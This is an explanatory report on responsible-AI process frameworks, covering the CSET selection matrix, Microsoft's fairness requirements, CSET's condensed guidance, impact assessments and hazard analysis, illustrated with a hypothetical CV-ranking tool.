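# Responsible-AI process frameworks for development and production teams: their steps and who performs them

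## What a process framework is and who it is written for

Responsible AI is the practice of building and running artificial intelligence systems so that the risks are small and the benefits are real. The risks include a model making more mistakes about one group of people than another, or a chatbot giving dangerous instructions. A process framework is written guidance that sets out tasks for practicing responsible AI, such as recording where training data came from or attacking a model before release to find its weak points. Companies, government agencies, international bodies and academic researchers have published dozens of these frameworks.

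*A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks* (Narayanan and Schoeberl, 2023), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, defines process frameworks as qualitative guidance that enables "systematic and actionable tasks". It defines tasks broadly, as any actions that bring a system into existence or support its use, including maintenance and opening a channel through which people can seek redress for harm. One such framework is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency.

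### Principles, toolkits, standards and laws

Four other things go by similar names. One is a list of principles, which states values and leaves the reader to work out how to act on them. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised 2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), contains five principles, covering inclusive growth, human rights, transparency, robustness and accountability. Under the fourth, AI systems "should be robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". An engineer who agrees with this may still not know what steps to take to achieve it.

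A technical toolkit is software, such as Fairlearn, a Python package that calculates a model's error rates for each group of people and includes algorithms for narrowing the gaps. Somebody still has to choose the groups, decide how large a gap is too large and act on the results, and a process framework can set out those steps. Narayanan and Schoeberl describe frameworks as a shell into which teams plug the right technical tools. They add that technical frameworks work only on systems that meet particular design requirements, whereas a team can adapt a written process to almost any system.

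Formal standards are harder to tell apart from process frameworks. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) quotes the International Organization for Standardization's definition of a standard as "a formula that describes the best way of doing something", which would also fit plenty of process frameworks. In practice, the two differ in who issues them and what follows from complying with them. The first harmonised European standard for AI, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service last updated that month. A high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, whereas following NIST's framework brings no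 such presumption.

The EU's AI Act is a binding law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose and prohibits some practices outright. Its rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety law already covers. In 2026, lawmakers postponed the rules to these dates, partly because the standards bodies had missed their deadlines. Most of the standards are still in development, so teams preparing for the Act have to rely largely on voluntary guidance for the details.

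A document's title is a poor guide to its type. Narayanan and Schoeberl class two documents as process frameworks: the *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard*, which is the company's own guidance, and the NIST report *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*.

### The stages of a system's life and the people who work on it

Most frameworks assume a lifecycle, the series of stages from first idea to retirement. The stage names vary, but Narayanan and Schoeberl find that frameworks usually include some combination of seven stages. The task descriptions in *Appendix A* of NIST's framework help explain what the stages involve.

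- Design: the team writes down what the system is for, what it assumes and where people will use it.
- Data collection and processing: the team gathers and cleans the examples from which the model will learn, and documents them.
- Training: the team selects a model and adjusts it until it performs the task on those examples.
- Evaluation: testers check whether the model and the system around it do what the design called for.
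- Deployment: the team puts the system into use, often after a pilot and a check that it works with older software.
- Monitoring: operators regularly assess the system's outputs and effects, and track errors that people report.
- Decommissioning: the organisation takes the system out of service.

The OECD defines seven very similar phases. It notes that they often repeat and need not happen in order, and that an organisation may decide to retire a system at any point while it is running. Early choices also constrain later ones. Narayanan and Schoeberl point out that the measures of success a team picks at the start influence which tests it runs months later. One framework in their collection, *Cognitive Project Management for AI*, adds a stage before all of these, in which the organisation considers whether the problem needs AI at all.

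A development and production team consists of the people who design, build, test, operate and monitor the system. Narayanan and Schoeberl list five typical jobs.

- Engineers build the model and the software around it, and keep both working.
- Data scientists prepare and analyse data, train models and study how a model's output changes with its input.
- Product managers decide what the product should do and for whom, and coordinate the work.
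- User researchers study how people will perceive the system and interact with it.
- Domain experts know the field, the law or the people concerned, and raise points that engineers may overlook.

Testers and operators belong to the team too. NIST's *Audience* (2023), a chapter of the same framework, recommends separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it. Who deals with a fault also depends on the stage. If a system behaves unexpectedly during development, Narayanan and Schoeberl would involve the project manager and the data scientist or engineer building it. After deployment, they would also consult the product owner, who is responsible for the system's performance.

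### The CSET matrix

The division between development and production teams and governance teams comes from the same brief, which CSET published in June 2023. Narayanan and Schoeberl wanted to help organisations choose among frameworks that had become too numerous to compare one by one, so they built a matrix with two dimensions, user and utility. The user is the person who has to carry out the framework's instructions, usually not the end user of the AI system. Utility is what the framework focuses on.

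Governance teams are the executives, owners and board members who oversee AI work, set policy and approve decisions. *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks* (Narayanan, 2023), a short summary with the same title as the brief, gives sample tasks for both development and governance teams. A development team might stress-test a model with adversarial attacks or document the sources of its training data. A governance team might hire outside auditors or assess the economic impact of AI systems. Some people, such as lawyers, data protection officers and records managers, don't fit neatly into either team. In an invented example from the brief, a company lawyer who writes data protection policy takes her opening questions for the engineers from a governance framework, then turns to development frameworks for the technical detail.

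To find frameworks, Narayanan and Schoeberl started from three well-known ones: *Datasheets for Datasets*, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* and *FactSheets*, a format in which suppliers of AI services declare how their product works. They followed the references in all three, then used Google Scholar to review the 50 most-cited works that cite them. They also searched issues of eight AI newsletters from January 2021 to June 2022 for the word "framework", and took suggestions from colleagues. They included a document if it was free, openly available and organised around actionable tasks, and its main purpose was to help an organisation implement responsible AI.

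The matrix excludes regulation and other mandatory guidance, as well as standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, many of which cost money or were unfinished. It also excludes bare lists of principles, technical tools, guidance on buying AI, and checklists that did not group their steps under clear themes. Some of these decisions look borderline. Taxonomies were excluded, for instance, yet the matrix includes the OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*, which is listed as recommending an assessment of AI's impact on human rights and democratic values.

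They sorted the remaining frameworks by focus. A components framework addresses individual parts of a system, such as the data or the model. It suits someone who needs to know how a dataset's gaps will affect results, but is of little use to an executive asking whether the whole product is worth having. A lifecycle framework arranges tasks by stage, which helps with planning and with working out when a risk arises and who should manage it. It helps less with work that belongs to no stage, such as building a culture of safety. A characteristics framework groups tasks under properties such as privacy, fairness or explainability. Narayanan and Schoeberl warn that this type lends itself to ethics washing, in which an organisation advertises values it does not intend to act on.

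A framework can belong to more than one category. The paper puts the number of frameworks at "approximately 40" in one place and "more than 40" in another, and its two tables contain 45 entries.

| Focus of the framework | Development and production team | Governance team |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristics only | 5 | 9 |
| Components only | 4 | 0 |
| Lifecycle only | 0 | 7 |
| Components and lifecycle | 3 | 5 |
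| Components and characteristics | 2 | 4 |
| Lifecycle and characteristics | 0 | 2 |
| All three | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 31 |

Fourteen of the 45 frameworks suit development and production teams, and a little over twice as many suit governance teams. Characteristics are the most common focus, appearing in 26 frameworks. Narayanan and Schoeberl attribute this to the "high signaling power" of characteristics and to how easily an organisation can espouse a value without implementing it. About half of the fourteen development frameworks are formats for documenting data or models. This may be partly because the search started from three documentation formats. The figures describe only this collection, not all existing frameworks.

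No development framework in the matrix is organized around the lifecycle alone. The three that address the lifecycle also address components: *Datasheets for Datasets*, a second framework on accountability for datasets, and a testing framework for systems made of several autonomous agents. Narayanan and Schoeberl suggest that lifecycle frameworks tend to be governance frameworks because managers may have to agree before anyone builds, changes or removes a system. No governance framework addresses components alone, which they attribute to the technical knowledge needed to take a system apart.

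The development frameworks contain only tasks for development and production staff, while most of the governance frameworks, though addressed to managers, contain tasks for these staff as well as for others. Because documents with mixed tasks are classed as governance frameworks, the figure of fourteen understates how much guidance exists for people who build systems. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, for example, is a governance framework in the matrix, but the second of its four steps, model building, consists of data collection, pre-processing, training and testing, which are work for data scientists and engineers. Its first step includes keeping procurement records and its last includes audits, which fall to other people. A data scientist who consulted only the development frameworks would miss the guidance on model building in this paper.

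### Missing audiences and the case for generality

The matrix had to specify users because, according to Narayanan and Schoeberl, many frameworks name no audience and others name one too broad to help, such as "AI practitioners" or "groups responsible for implementing AI systems". Whoever selects such a framework cannot tell which colleague should do what. This may not matter much to a large company, but they think organisations with fewer resources may give up on the framework altogether.

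NIST's framework has a chapter on its audience. The primary readers are people who perform or manage the design, development, deployment, evaluation and use of AI systems. A second audience, which informs the first, includes trade associations, researchers, advocacy groups and people whom a system might affect. The appendix is more specific. For design tasks alone, it lists fourteen kinds of participant, from data engineers to system funders and members of affected communities, but it does not match any of them to a particular task such as cleaning the data.

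Narayanan and Schoeberl nevertheless defend general frameworks. A small team working on image recognition and a company with a division for testing large language models cannot follow the same detailed instructions, but a framework without rigid requirements can serve both. General guidance can also give context to the numbers that technical tools produce and serve as a basis for more detailed standards.

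That is a good argument for leaving the method open, but a weaker one for leaving out who does the work. A framework can let a team choose its own fairness test and still make clear that a data scientist should run it and a product manager should see the result. Because job titles and reporting lines vary between organisations, *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026), a later CSET guide, assigns steps to functional teams rather than individual positions. It also notes that many frameworks still ignore roles entirely.

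The matrix dates from 2023, and the newsletter search ended five months before ChatGPT's release. The brief illustrates the matrix with invented users and reports no trial with real ones. Much more guidance has been published since, and CSET's *Key Takeaways from “Harmonizing AI Guidance”* counts over 7,000 recommended practices in 52 documents. Entries in the matrix are changing too. NIST is revising its framework, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's list of fourteen kinds of participant in design tasks currently includes experts in diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, so the revision may change who takes part as well as what they do.

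## How a framework turns a value into a team's task

Before an engineer can act on a value such as fairness, someone has to turn it into work. The usual method is to state a goal, such as an outcome that would count as fair in a particular kind of product, and then list requirements, which are the steps for reaching that goal. The team converts each requirement into tasks for its own system, assigns each task to a person and keeps evidence that the person did it, such as a table of test results. Many frameworks supply only the first part of this process and leave the rest to the team.

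### One fairness goal at Microsoft

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the rules that its product teams follow, states most of these connections explicitly. Microsoft published version 2 in June 2022 without its internal links and examples (Microsoft, 2022). The document divides the company's six AI principles into 17 goals. Microsoft (2022) explained in a blog post about the release that goals are outcomes that teams must strive to secure and requirements are the steps they must take to get there. Recommended tools and practices are optional and help with particular requirements.

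Microsoft divides fairness into three goals. F1 concerns quality of service, and applies to a speech recogniser that mishears some accents. F2 concerns the allocation of resources and opportunities in fields such as employment and housing, and applies to software that ranks job applicants. F3 concerns outputs that stereotype, demean or erase groups of people, and applies to an image generator that draws every nurse as a woman. Microsoft therefore doesn't need a general definition of fairness. A team has to work out which of these kinds of unfairness its product could cause, and the answer may be all three.

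Under F1, a system should provide "a similar quality of service for identified demographic groups". F1 applies when the quality of service might differ between demographic groups and Microsoft could remedy the difference by building the system differently. Its nine requirements are listed roughly in the order a team would carry them out.

| Requirement | What the team does | People Microsoft names | Evidence |
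|---|---|---|---|
| F1.1 | Identifies and ranks the groups at risk of worse service, including groups defined by a combination of factors | User researchers, domain experts and members of the groups (all recommended) | Entry in the impact assessment |
| F1.2 | Checks whether its datasets include those groups and collects data to fill gaps | None | Account of the process and its results |
| F1.3 | Chooses the components to test, the metrics and the test data | None | Evaluation plan |
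| F1.4 | Sets targets for each metric | None | Release criteria |
| F1.5 | Tests the system against the targets | None | Test results |
| F1.6 | Reworks the design to raise low scores and narrow gaps | An attorney (required) | Record of trade-offs |
| F1.7 | Looks for justifiable factors that explain any remaining shortfall | None | List of factors |
| F1.8 | Writes up the results and decides how often to test again | None | Results and a schedule |
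| F1.9 | Tells customers about remaining shortfalls and the reasons for them | None | Customer documentation |

Suppose a team is building a speech recogniser for Britain. Under F1.1 it might list older speakers, speakers with Glaswegian accents, and people in both groups. Microsoft recommends talking to members of such groups about how poor service would affect them, and suggests a discussion format called a Community Jury. Under F1.2 the team finds it has few recordings of older Glaswegians and pays for more. It picks word error rate as its metric, which is roughly the share of words the system gets wrong.

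F1.4 lets a team set a minimum level of performance for every group and requires it to set a maximum difference between groups. The team decides that no group's error rate may exceed 10% and that the gap between any two groups may not exceed four percentage points. In testing, the error rate is 5% for the best-served group and 8% for older Glaswegians, so the system meets both targets. Microsoft also lets teams express the gap in relative terms, and this choice can determine whether the team has a fairness problem to fix. If the team had required every group's error rate to be no more than a quarter higher than the best group's, the same system would have failed, because 8% is 60% higher than 5%.

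F1 is less clear about what happens when a system misses its targets. Two of Microsoft's other goals, on human oversight and on making a system's behaviour intelligible, require the team to consult the reviewers named in its impact assessment and write a plan for managing the gap. F1 has no such rule. The team reworks the design, identifies justifiable factors such as background noise, and publishes the gaps that remain, including any groups for which performance may fall below the minimum. Reviewers can still object, since a separate requirement has them review the impact assessment again before each new stage of release. But missing an F1 target mainly obliges the team to explain the shortfall and does not automatically stop a release.

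F1 is least specific about who does the work. The only person it specifically requires is the attorney, who advises on trade-offs between groups and overall performance. User researchers and domain experts appear only in the recommendations for the first requirement. Under other goals, Microsoft recommends that user researchers design some of the evaluations, but for F1 it does not indicate who should choose the metrics or run the tests, so the product manager, or whoever leads the team, has to decide.

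### The Standard in 2026

Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (September 2026), the company produced the first version in 2019 and the second in 2022. It added requirements for generative AI in 2023, then issued separate guidance in 2024 and 2025 on newer features such as persistent memory and increasingly autonomous agents. Over the following year, more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rework the whole document, and the company analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

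The 2022 version of Microsoft's Standard is a single list of goals, each with a note on the systems it covers. The current version is split into a Developer Chapter, which covers the company's own models, platform services and applications, and a Deployer Chapter, the Standard's first, which covers its use of other companies' AI applications. Core requirements apply at every layer of the technology, while scenario requirements apply only in certain cases, such as AI agents, the most advanced models, or chatbots that hold open-ended personal conversations and remember them. The first core requirement at every layer is to "know" the technology, which means working out which scenarios it falls under.

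Microsoft says it made the change because risk used to depend mainly on a single model, its training data and a defined use, whereas products now combine several models with outside tools and data. F1 fits the older arrangement. Under F1, a team that finds a gap should reconsider its training data, features, objective function (the quantity optimised in training) and training algorithm, but a team building on another company's finished model may control none of these.

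Microsoft's policy, engineering and research staff now jointly maintain guidance that translates the Standard's policy-level requirements into instructions engineers can use. Microsoft also plans to update the requirements regularly. In the year to June 2026, it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, though this figure does not measure how many changed as a result.

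### Requirements, practices, questions and templates

Microsoft uses requirements, under which a team must do something and usually document it so that a reviewer can check later. A team can still meet a requirement without setting a meaningful limit, because F1 lets the team choose the numbers. Under F1.4, the team must set a maximum gap, but the requirement doesn't limit its size. F1.4 also refers to "any" minimum level, which seems to allow a team to set none. A team that expects a gap of ten points can write down a target of twelve and pass with complete documentation.

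Google's *Responsible AI 实践* ("Responsible AI practices"), a page in Chinese and English, recommends practices that Google says are for developers and researchers designing AI systems. It covers many of the same topics as F1. It advises developers to set goals for the system to work fairly across, for example, a certain number of languages or age groups. It also advises them to compare rates of false alarms and misses for each subgroup, and to keep a set of difficult cases to rerun whenever they update the system.

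Google also explains its reasoning, which Microsoft seldom does. For example, a fire alarm should catch nearly every fire even if it sometimes goes off by mistake, so its developer should weigh misses more heavily than false alarms. A speech recogniser trained on American adults may work well for them but fail on teenagers' slang, some British accents or people who stutter, and its makers may discover this only after launch. Google sees no single technique that would guarantee fairness in every situation, because people disagree about what is fair.

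Following a practice therefore takes judgement, and a practice can help a developer whose problem no rule anticipated. However, nobody can tell whether the developer used any judgement. None of Google's fairness practices requires a written decision or anyone's approval, and several begin with "consider". A developer could read the page, think briefly about age groups and truthfully claim to have followed it.

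In July 2020, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, announced an AI ethics framework that relies on questions, along with a set of principles (*Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework*, 2020). A defence press report, C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020), describes the framework as six pages with ten objectives and a series of questions for practitioners in 17 agencies. Ben Huebner, who ran ODNI's civil liberties, privacy and transparency office, told reporters that the framework "isn't a checklist" and doesn't answer every question.

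Questions suit organisations whose work varies too much for common thresholds, and a good question can make a team notice something it had taken for granted. The questions are meant to draw out an explanation, but a team can answer many of them with just "yes, we considered bias", so someone has to read the answers and push back. C4ISRNET points out that the intelligence community's size, and the different mission of each agency, make it difficult to verify what anyone has done.

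Templates give a team sections to fill in. Microsoft's impact assessment is one, and Microsoft's guide to it has sections on the system's uses, its fitness for purpose, the people it may benefit or harm, and fairness. A template makes omissions easy to spot and lets reviewers compare projects. It can also tempt teams to copy text from an earlier product, which is harder to notice than a blank section. Microsoft's main protection against this is a reviewer, who must approve the assessment before development starts. The team must then update the assessment at least once a year and whenever they add an intended use.

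These forms work better together. For example, F1.1 is a requirement, the team records its answer in a template, and the recommended practices beside it include suggestions about whom to ask. In any form, the answers hardest to fake contain something another person can check, such as a list of groups, the name of a dataset or a target dated before the test.

### From 7,741 recommendations to 232 steps

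While Microsoft began with its own principles, researchers at CSET collected what other organisations already recommend and looked for the tasks in it. *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) uses a mix of quantitative and qualitative methods to condense 7,741 recommendations into 258, drawing on 52 documents by governments, standards bodies, industry groups, think tanks and universities. A CSET summary arranges the 258 under 34 topics in five categories: governance, safety, security, privacy, and detection and response. Each recommendation also has an "AI score", intended to show where new AI guidance overlaps with what organisations already do. CSET estimates that a reader would otherwise need seven or more frameworks to cover as much.

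Even a condensed recommendation can contain several jobs. Under recommendation IT.1, for example, an organisation should articulate its mission, develop a strategy for its objectives, and align its information technology (IT) initiatives and systems with its goals. For the 2026 guide, Crichton and colleagues split every recommendation into pairs of an action and a subject. IT.1 produced four pairs: articulate mission, develop strategy, align IT initiatives and align systems. Many of the 814 pairs from the whole set overlapped, so the researchers used their judgement to group similar ones until 232 remained. Each of these became a step in the guide.

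The researchers also used the pairs to organise the guide. The actions roughly matched the phases of software development, so they sorted them into five stages, from review and planning to operation, and then into 19 substages with names such as Define, Develop, Test and Monitor. The subjects matched seven levels, from the whole organisation through its operations, workforce, infrastructure and data to the model and the finished system. The researchers then added the teams likely to be involved, more detailed instructions, and links to some of the 1,200 or more resources they had collected.

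The step on testing a model for fairness shows the result. It sits in the Test substage, which comes before the decision to approve a system, and at the level of the model. Its owner is Trust & Safety, the team that the guide makes responsible for preventing harmful outputs and assessing the impact of AI. Two codes, FS.2 and SI.1, lead back to the 258 recommendations, one under the topic of fairness and synthetic content and the other under societal impact. The step has six instructions, each with a link to further reading:

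- Test the model with several fairness metrics that suit the ethical and social context.
- Test automated decision-making systems for discrimination and other unfairness.
- Look at real outcomes and trade-offs for the groups affected, as well as at whether their scores are equal.
- If the training data is synthetic, use statistical comparisons to detect bias between human and AI-generated outputs.
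- Consider using deliberately biased synthetic data to see how the model performs under different conditions.
- Test how well people can explain and interpret the model's behaviour.

This step is broader than F1 but less demanding. Following the instruction about real outcomes, for instance, could reveal harm that a comparison of error rates would miss. But the step doesn't require the team to list the groups, set a target or keep a particular record. The guide covers parts of that work in separate steps for defining release criteria and checking them at approval.

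Other teams handle other fairness work, such as the Data team, which tests the training data for bias, a step that also derives from FS.2. Product and Innovation, which oversees research and development, are responsible for reducing the model's bias. This division makes some sense, because the people who test the model are not the ones who have to fix it. But one department has to report a finding to another before anything changes, and the guide has a separate step for communicating test results.

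Crichton and colleagues chose the links to help readers carry out a step, and do not present them as evidence that the step is worthwhile. Recommendations are in the guide because they emerged from the 52 documents, so the 232 steps record what writers of guidance tend to recommend. The method cannot show whether a given step reduces harm. The guide is meant for every sector and use, and Crichton and colleagues advise readers to treat it as a baseline and look for more specific guidance where they can.

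### Teams, roles and named people

Crichton and colleagues named teams as a compromise. They didn't prescribe individual jobs because these vary between organisations, but they thought leaving out ownership would be a disservice to readers who wanted detail. The guide lists 19 functional teams, each with the senior executive who would normally lead it, whereas Narayanan and Schoeberl had sorted users into two groups.

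The compromise leaves open who does each task. The column of team names is headed "Owner", but the text describes these teams only as "likely to be involved". A company of twelve people has no Trust & Safety department, and a large company that has one must still decide which analyst will run the fairness test and who will sign off on the result.

Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024) wrote *RAI Guidelines* for designers, researchers, developers and product managers. All five authors worked at Nokia or its research arm, Nokia Bell Labs. They thought that existing checklists and guideline cards rarely reflected current regulation, and that most tools suited only one kind of specialist, such as machine learning engineers.

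They began by coding 17 papers on subjects such as fairness, explainability, energy use and documentation, a selection they acknowledge was not a systematic review. From these they drew up a first catalogue of 16 techniques. Each technique states what needs doing but not how to do it, like a software requirement rather than a software design. One technique, for example, is to evaluate a system across demographic groups using common fairness metrics. Because it doesn't prescribe the implementation, a product manager can discuss whether the team has picked the right groups without having to follow the code.

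The researchers then refined the catalogue through interviews with ten AI researchers and engineers, and workshops with four standardisation experts. They also compared it with international standards and the EU's AI Act, which had not yet become law. The final version has 22 guidelines.

To evaluate the guidelines, Constantinides and colleagues built an interactive tool based on a preliminary study with ten practitioners. They then asked 14 AI researchers, engineers, designers and managers from one large technology company to try the tool, and interviewed them. Constantinides and colleagues concluded that the guidelines were grounded in regulation, worked for people in different roles, and encouraged reflection early in development.

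This is reasonable evidence that AI professionals at one company found the guidelines usable. It is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that the guidelines serve non-technical roles, since the closest participants to such roles were designers and managers. Interviews about a tool also can't show that anyone would do the work once a deadline approached.

The paper also reviews earlier research relevant to Microsoft's recommended tools. In one study, data scientists often struggled to understand visualisations from InterpretML, which Microsoft recommends under F1 for explaining models. In another, less experienced developers used only a few of the metrics that fairness toolkits offer. Assigning a task to the right job title may therefore not be enough if the person needs training to do it. Constantinides and colleagues add that practitioners often end up passing information between technical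 and non-technical colleagues, work that few task lists mention, because their organisations provide little support for it.

The US military's responsible AI toolkit, hosted by Tradewind AI, is more direct. Its questionnaire has well over twenty questions about who will do each job, including who triages incidents, who tests whether people could misuse the system, who watches for misuse once it is running, who decides to retrain it or switch it off, and who is responsible for evaluating trade-offs. Microsoft's F1.6 instructs the team to consult an attorney about trade-offs but doesn't specify who makes the decision.

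A person named as responsible may lack the time or power to do the job. For one duty, managing changes to a system during development, the questionnaire also asks whether the person has the authority to assess changes and order corrections, has full access to the system's inputs, outputs and test metrics, and has prepared for someone else to take over. A team answering honestly would find it hard to say yes to all of these questions if the person were responsible in name only.

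Most of the other questions require only a name. A small team would probably give the same two or three names throughout, but its manager would still see how much depends on those people.

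## Listing possible harms before anything is built

In most frameworks, the team begins by deciding whether AI suits the problem and stating the system's intended use. It also lists the people affected and records what could go wrong and who could be hurt, while the plan is still easy to change.

Suppose a retailer receives about 400 applications for each job in its call centre. Its software team proposes a tool that scores every CV from 0 to 100, so that recruiters can read only the top 20.

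### Deciding whether to use AI

*Principles in Action*, a playbook from the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute, tells teams to start with a human need before considering whether AI can meet it. The retailer needs to find good staff without spending a week on each vacancy. If the team finds that half the applicants can't work the advertised shifts, one extra question on the application form would screen them out. The playbook advises against AI when a rule-based solution will do the job, or when a company and its customers need to know exactly why something happened. A rejected applicant may well want to know why. But the playbook also lists recognising patterns in text among AI's strengths, which counts in the tool's favour. These lists can't settle whether to build the tool, but they give the product manager specific objections to answer.

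The institute also has teams compare the harm each kind of error would do. If the tool ranks an unsuitable applicant in the top 20, a recruiter wastes a few minutes. If it leaves out a good applicant, that person loses the chance of a job. The retailer never finds out, because nobody interviews that person, so its records will make the tool look better than it is.

### An impact assessment, field by field

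An impact assessment is a structured record of whom a system may affect, how it may harm them and what the team will do about it. The template that Microsoft (2022) released with its Responsible AI Standard has five sections: the system, its intended uses, its adverse impact, its data and a summary of harms. In the accompanying guide, Microsoft (2022) marks the parts that need teamwork and recommends at least one session for each activity, with people of different expertise. Microsoft doesn't say who should fill in the other fields, so any job listed for them in the table below is only a sensible suggestion.

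| Part of the form | Possible entry for the ranking tool | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Description, purpose and features | Scores CVs, which recruiters now read in order of arrival | Product manager |
| Release dates, places and languages | Pilot in Leeds in March, in English only | Product manager |
| Intended uses | Recruiters at head office use the scores to choose which 20 CVs to read | Whole team |
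| Fitness for purpose | Trial comparing the tool's top 20 with recruiters' own choices | User researcher, data scientist |
| People affected, benefits and harms | Applicants hear back sooner, but good ones with unusual CVs may never reach a recruiter | Whole team |
| People who oversee the system | Head of recruitment, who can switch it off | Product manager |
| Fairness | Parents returning to work; people who write English as a second language | Whole team |
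| Readiness, task complexity, role of humans, setting | Four multiple-choice answers | Engineer |
| Adverse impact | Limitations, likely failures, misuse and uses to avoid | Whole team |
| Data | Needs applications from all regions; existing records cover only two | Data scientist |
| Summary of harms and first mitigations | Recruiters also read ten random CVs from outside the top 20 | Whole team |
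| Sign-off | Approval before development starts | Product manager, then reviewers |

Microsoft has the team list everything anyone might do with the system, however outlandish, and then sort the list into categories that include intended uses, unsupported uses and misuses. An intended use has to state who will use the system, for what and where. For a tool that scores CVs, choosing which CVs to read is an intended use. An unsupported use is one that the team can foresee but has not designed or tested for, such as a manager consulting old scores when deciding whom to make redundant. An applicant who hides keywords in white text to raise a score is misusing the tool.

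Microsoft considers the table of people affected one of the most important parts of the form. The guide gives ten prompts for filling it in. Six cover people with a direct connection to the system: users, the people it evaluates, those who oversee it, its owners, its builders and malicious actors. The other four cover communities, bystanders, people connected to someone in the first group, and regulators and campaigners. Using these four, the retailer might add applicants' families and a town where the call centre is the main employer.

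Microsoft illustrates the exercise with an imaginary tool that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital. The team lists emergency and scheduled surgery patients separately, because the predictions are less accurate for emergencies and the staff are under more stress. Similarly, the retailer's team could separate school leavers, whose CVs are short, from people with twenty years' experience. The hospital team leaves out past patients, reasoning that their records are anonymised and the running system can't affect them. This seems hasty, because people can sometimes be identified from anonymised medical records.

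The multiple-choice fields are easier to fill in but can hide a problem. Under "role of humans", the retailer's engineer could truthfully tick the option in which people make decisions based on the system's output, because recruiters choose whom to interview. But nobody reads the CV of the applicant in 200th place, so the tool's ranking alone rules that person out.

Under "adverse impact," the team describes predictable failures and checks the system against Microsoft's three triggers for a Sensitive Use: a serious effect on someone's legal position or life opportunities, a risk of physical or psychological injury, and a threat to human rights. Access to employment falls under the first, so a team at Microsoft would have to report the ranking tool to the company's Office of Responsible AI, and people outside the team would learn of it early.

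Finally, the team collects the harms from every part of the form into one table, matches each to a goal in the Standard and writes down its first ideas for reducing it. If the team can't yet reduce a harm, it discusses that harm with potential reviewers. The product manager checks that the form is complete. Reviewers confirm that people with different expertise contributed, and the team obtains any approvals its organisation requires. The confirmation printed on the form covers only who took part, so reviewers have to read the list of harms to judge its quality.

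Microsoft built this form around its own rules. In 2024, another group of researchers designed a template around regulations, for people in different roles and for many kinds of system. They reviewed existing assessments and interviewed two compliance experts to decide what the template should contain, then designed it with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts. Like Microsoft's form, it concentrates on the system's intended use.

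### Tracing a harm back to a component

Engineers in safety-critical industries use an older method called hazard analysis. They identify hazards, which are system states that could lead to harm, and trace each one to the parts that could cause it. One version, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), combines guide words such as "no" or "more" with things the system does. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) applies the idea to an underwater robot. Combining "no" with "action" describes a robot that does nothing while the current pushes it off course. One cause is a sensor that sends no data, and adding a second guidance system that uses sound would reduce the risk. The analysis covers the whole system, the stages of the machine learning lifecycle and the inside of the model.

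For the retailer, combining "no" with "score" describes an applicant who gets no score and so doesn't appear in the ranking. The cause might be software that can't extract text from a scanned CV, and the remedy is to send unreadable files to a recruiter. An engineer could work through this in a few minutes and would know which component to fix.

This approach works well for parts that break, but a machine learning model can cause harm while working as designed. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) therefore separates three limits that are easy to confuse: how close an output must be to the right answer to count as accurate, how much error the system's requirements allow, and the safety threshold, beyond which the output could put the whole system in a hazardous state.

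Suppose the retailer treats an experienced recruiter's score as the right answer. The team counts the tool's score as accurate if it is within three points of the recruiter's, and its requirements allow an error of up to ten. But only five points separate the applicant in tenth place from the one in thirtieth. If the tool scores the tenth-placed applicant six points too low, it still meets its requirements, but the applicant drops out of the top 20. The team could discover this before building anything by checking how close together the scores recruiters give applicants are.

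Smith and colleagues then classify harmful outputs by whether they are accurate and whether the team could have expected them from its requirements and testing. Their examples come from cars and aircraft, but they intend the categories to cover ordinary business software too.

| Type of output | Example from Smith and colleagues | Equivalent in the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A car correctly locates lane markings that roadworks have made obsolete, and follows them | The tool correctly predicts whom past managers would have chosen, and those managers avoided people with career breaks |
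| Expected, with error | Sensor errors make lane edges seem farther away than they are | A score is six points too low |
| Unexpected and accurate | A drone avoids a collision by turning left, as its training rewarded, when air rules require a right turn | A tool trained to favour people likely to accept an offer marks down everyone with a long commute |
| Unexpected, with error | A car fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background | A new CV layout scrambles the text, and the score is meaningless |

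The classification helps a team choose a remedy. Smith and colleagues think prevention can deal with much of the expected harm. The team can include the known danger in its training and test data, or penalise it in the training objective. The retailer might stop using past managers' choices as the target. Dealing with unexpected harm depends more on catching it once the system is running, for example with a monitor that disconnects the model when its outputs cross a safety limit, or a second model, built differently, that reveals disagreements with the first. An engineer needs to plan for these safeguards early because they affect the design of the whole system.

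A team using a questionnaire can easily miss the problem in the first row of the table. Microsoft's template has a field for predictable failures, including false positives and false negatives, but a tool that accurately reproduces managers' past choices has not failed in that sense. The team might record the problem in the fairness field if somebody thinks of career breaks. In hazard analysis, the team has to consider outputs that are accurate but harmful, and then look for the cause in the data or the training objective.

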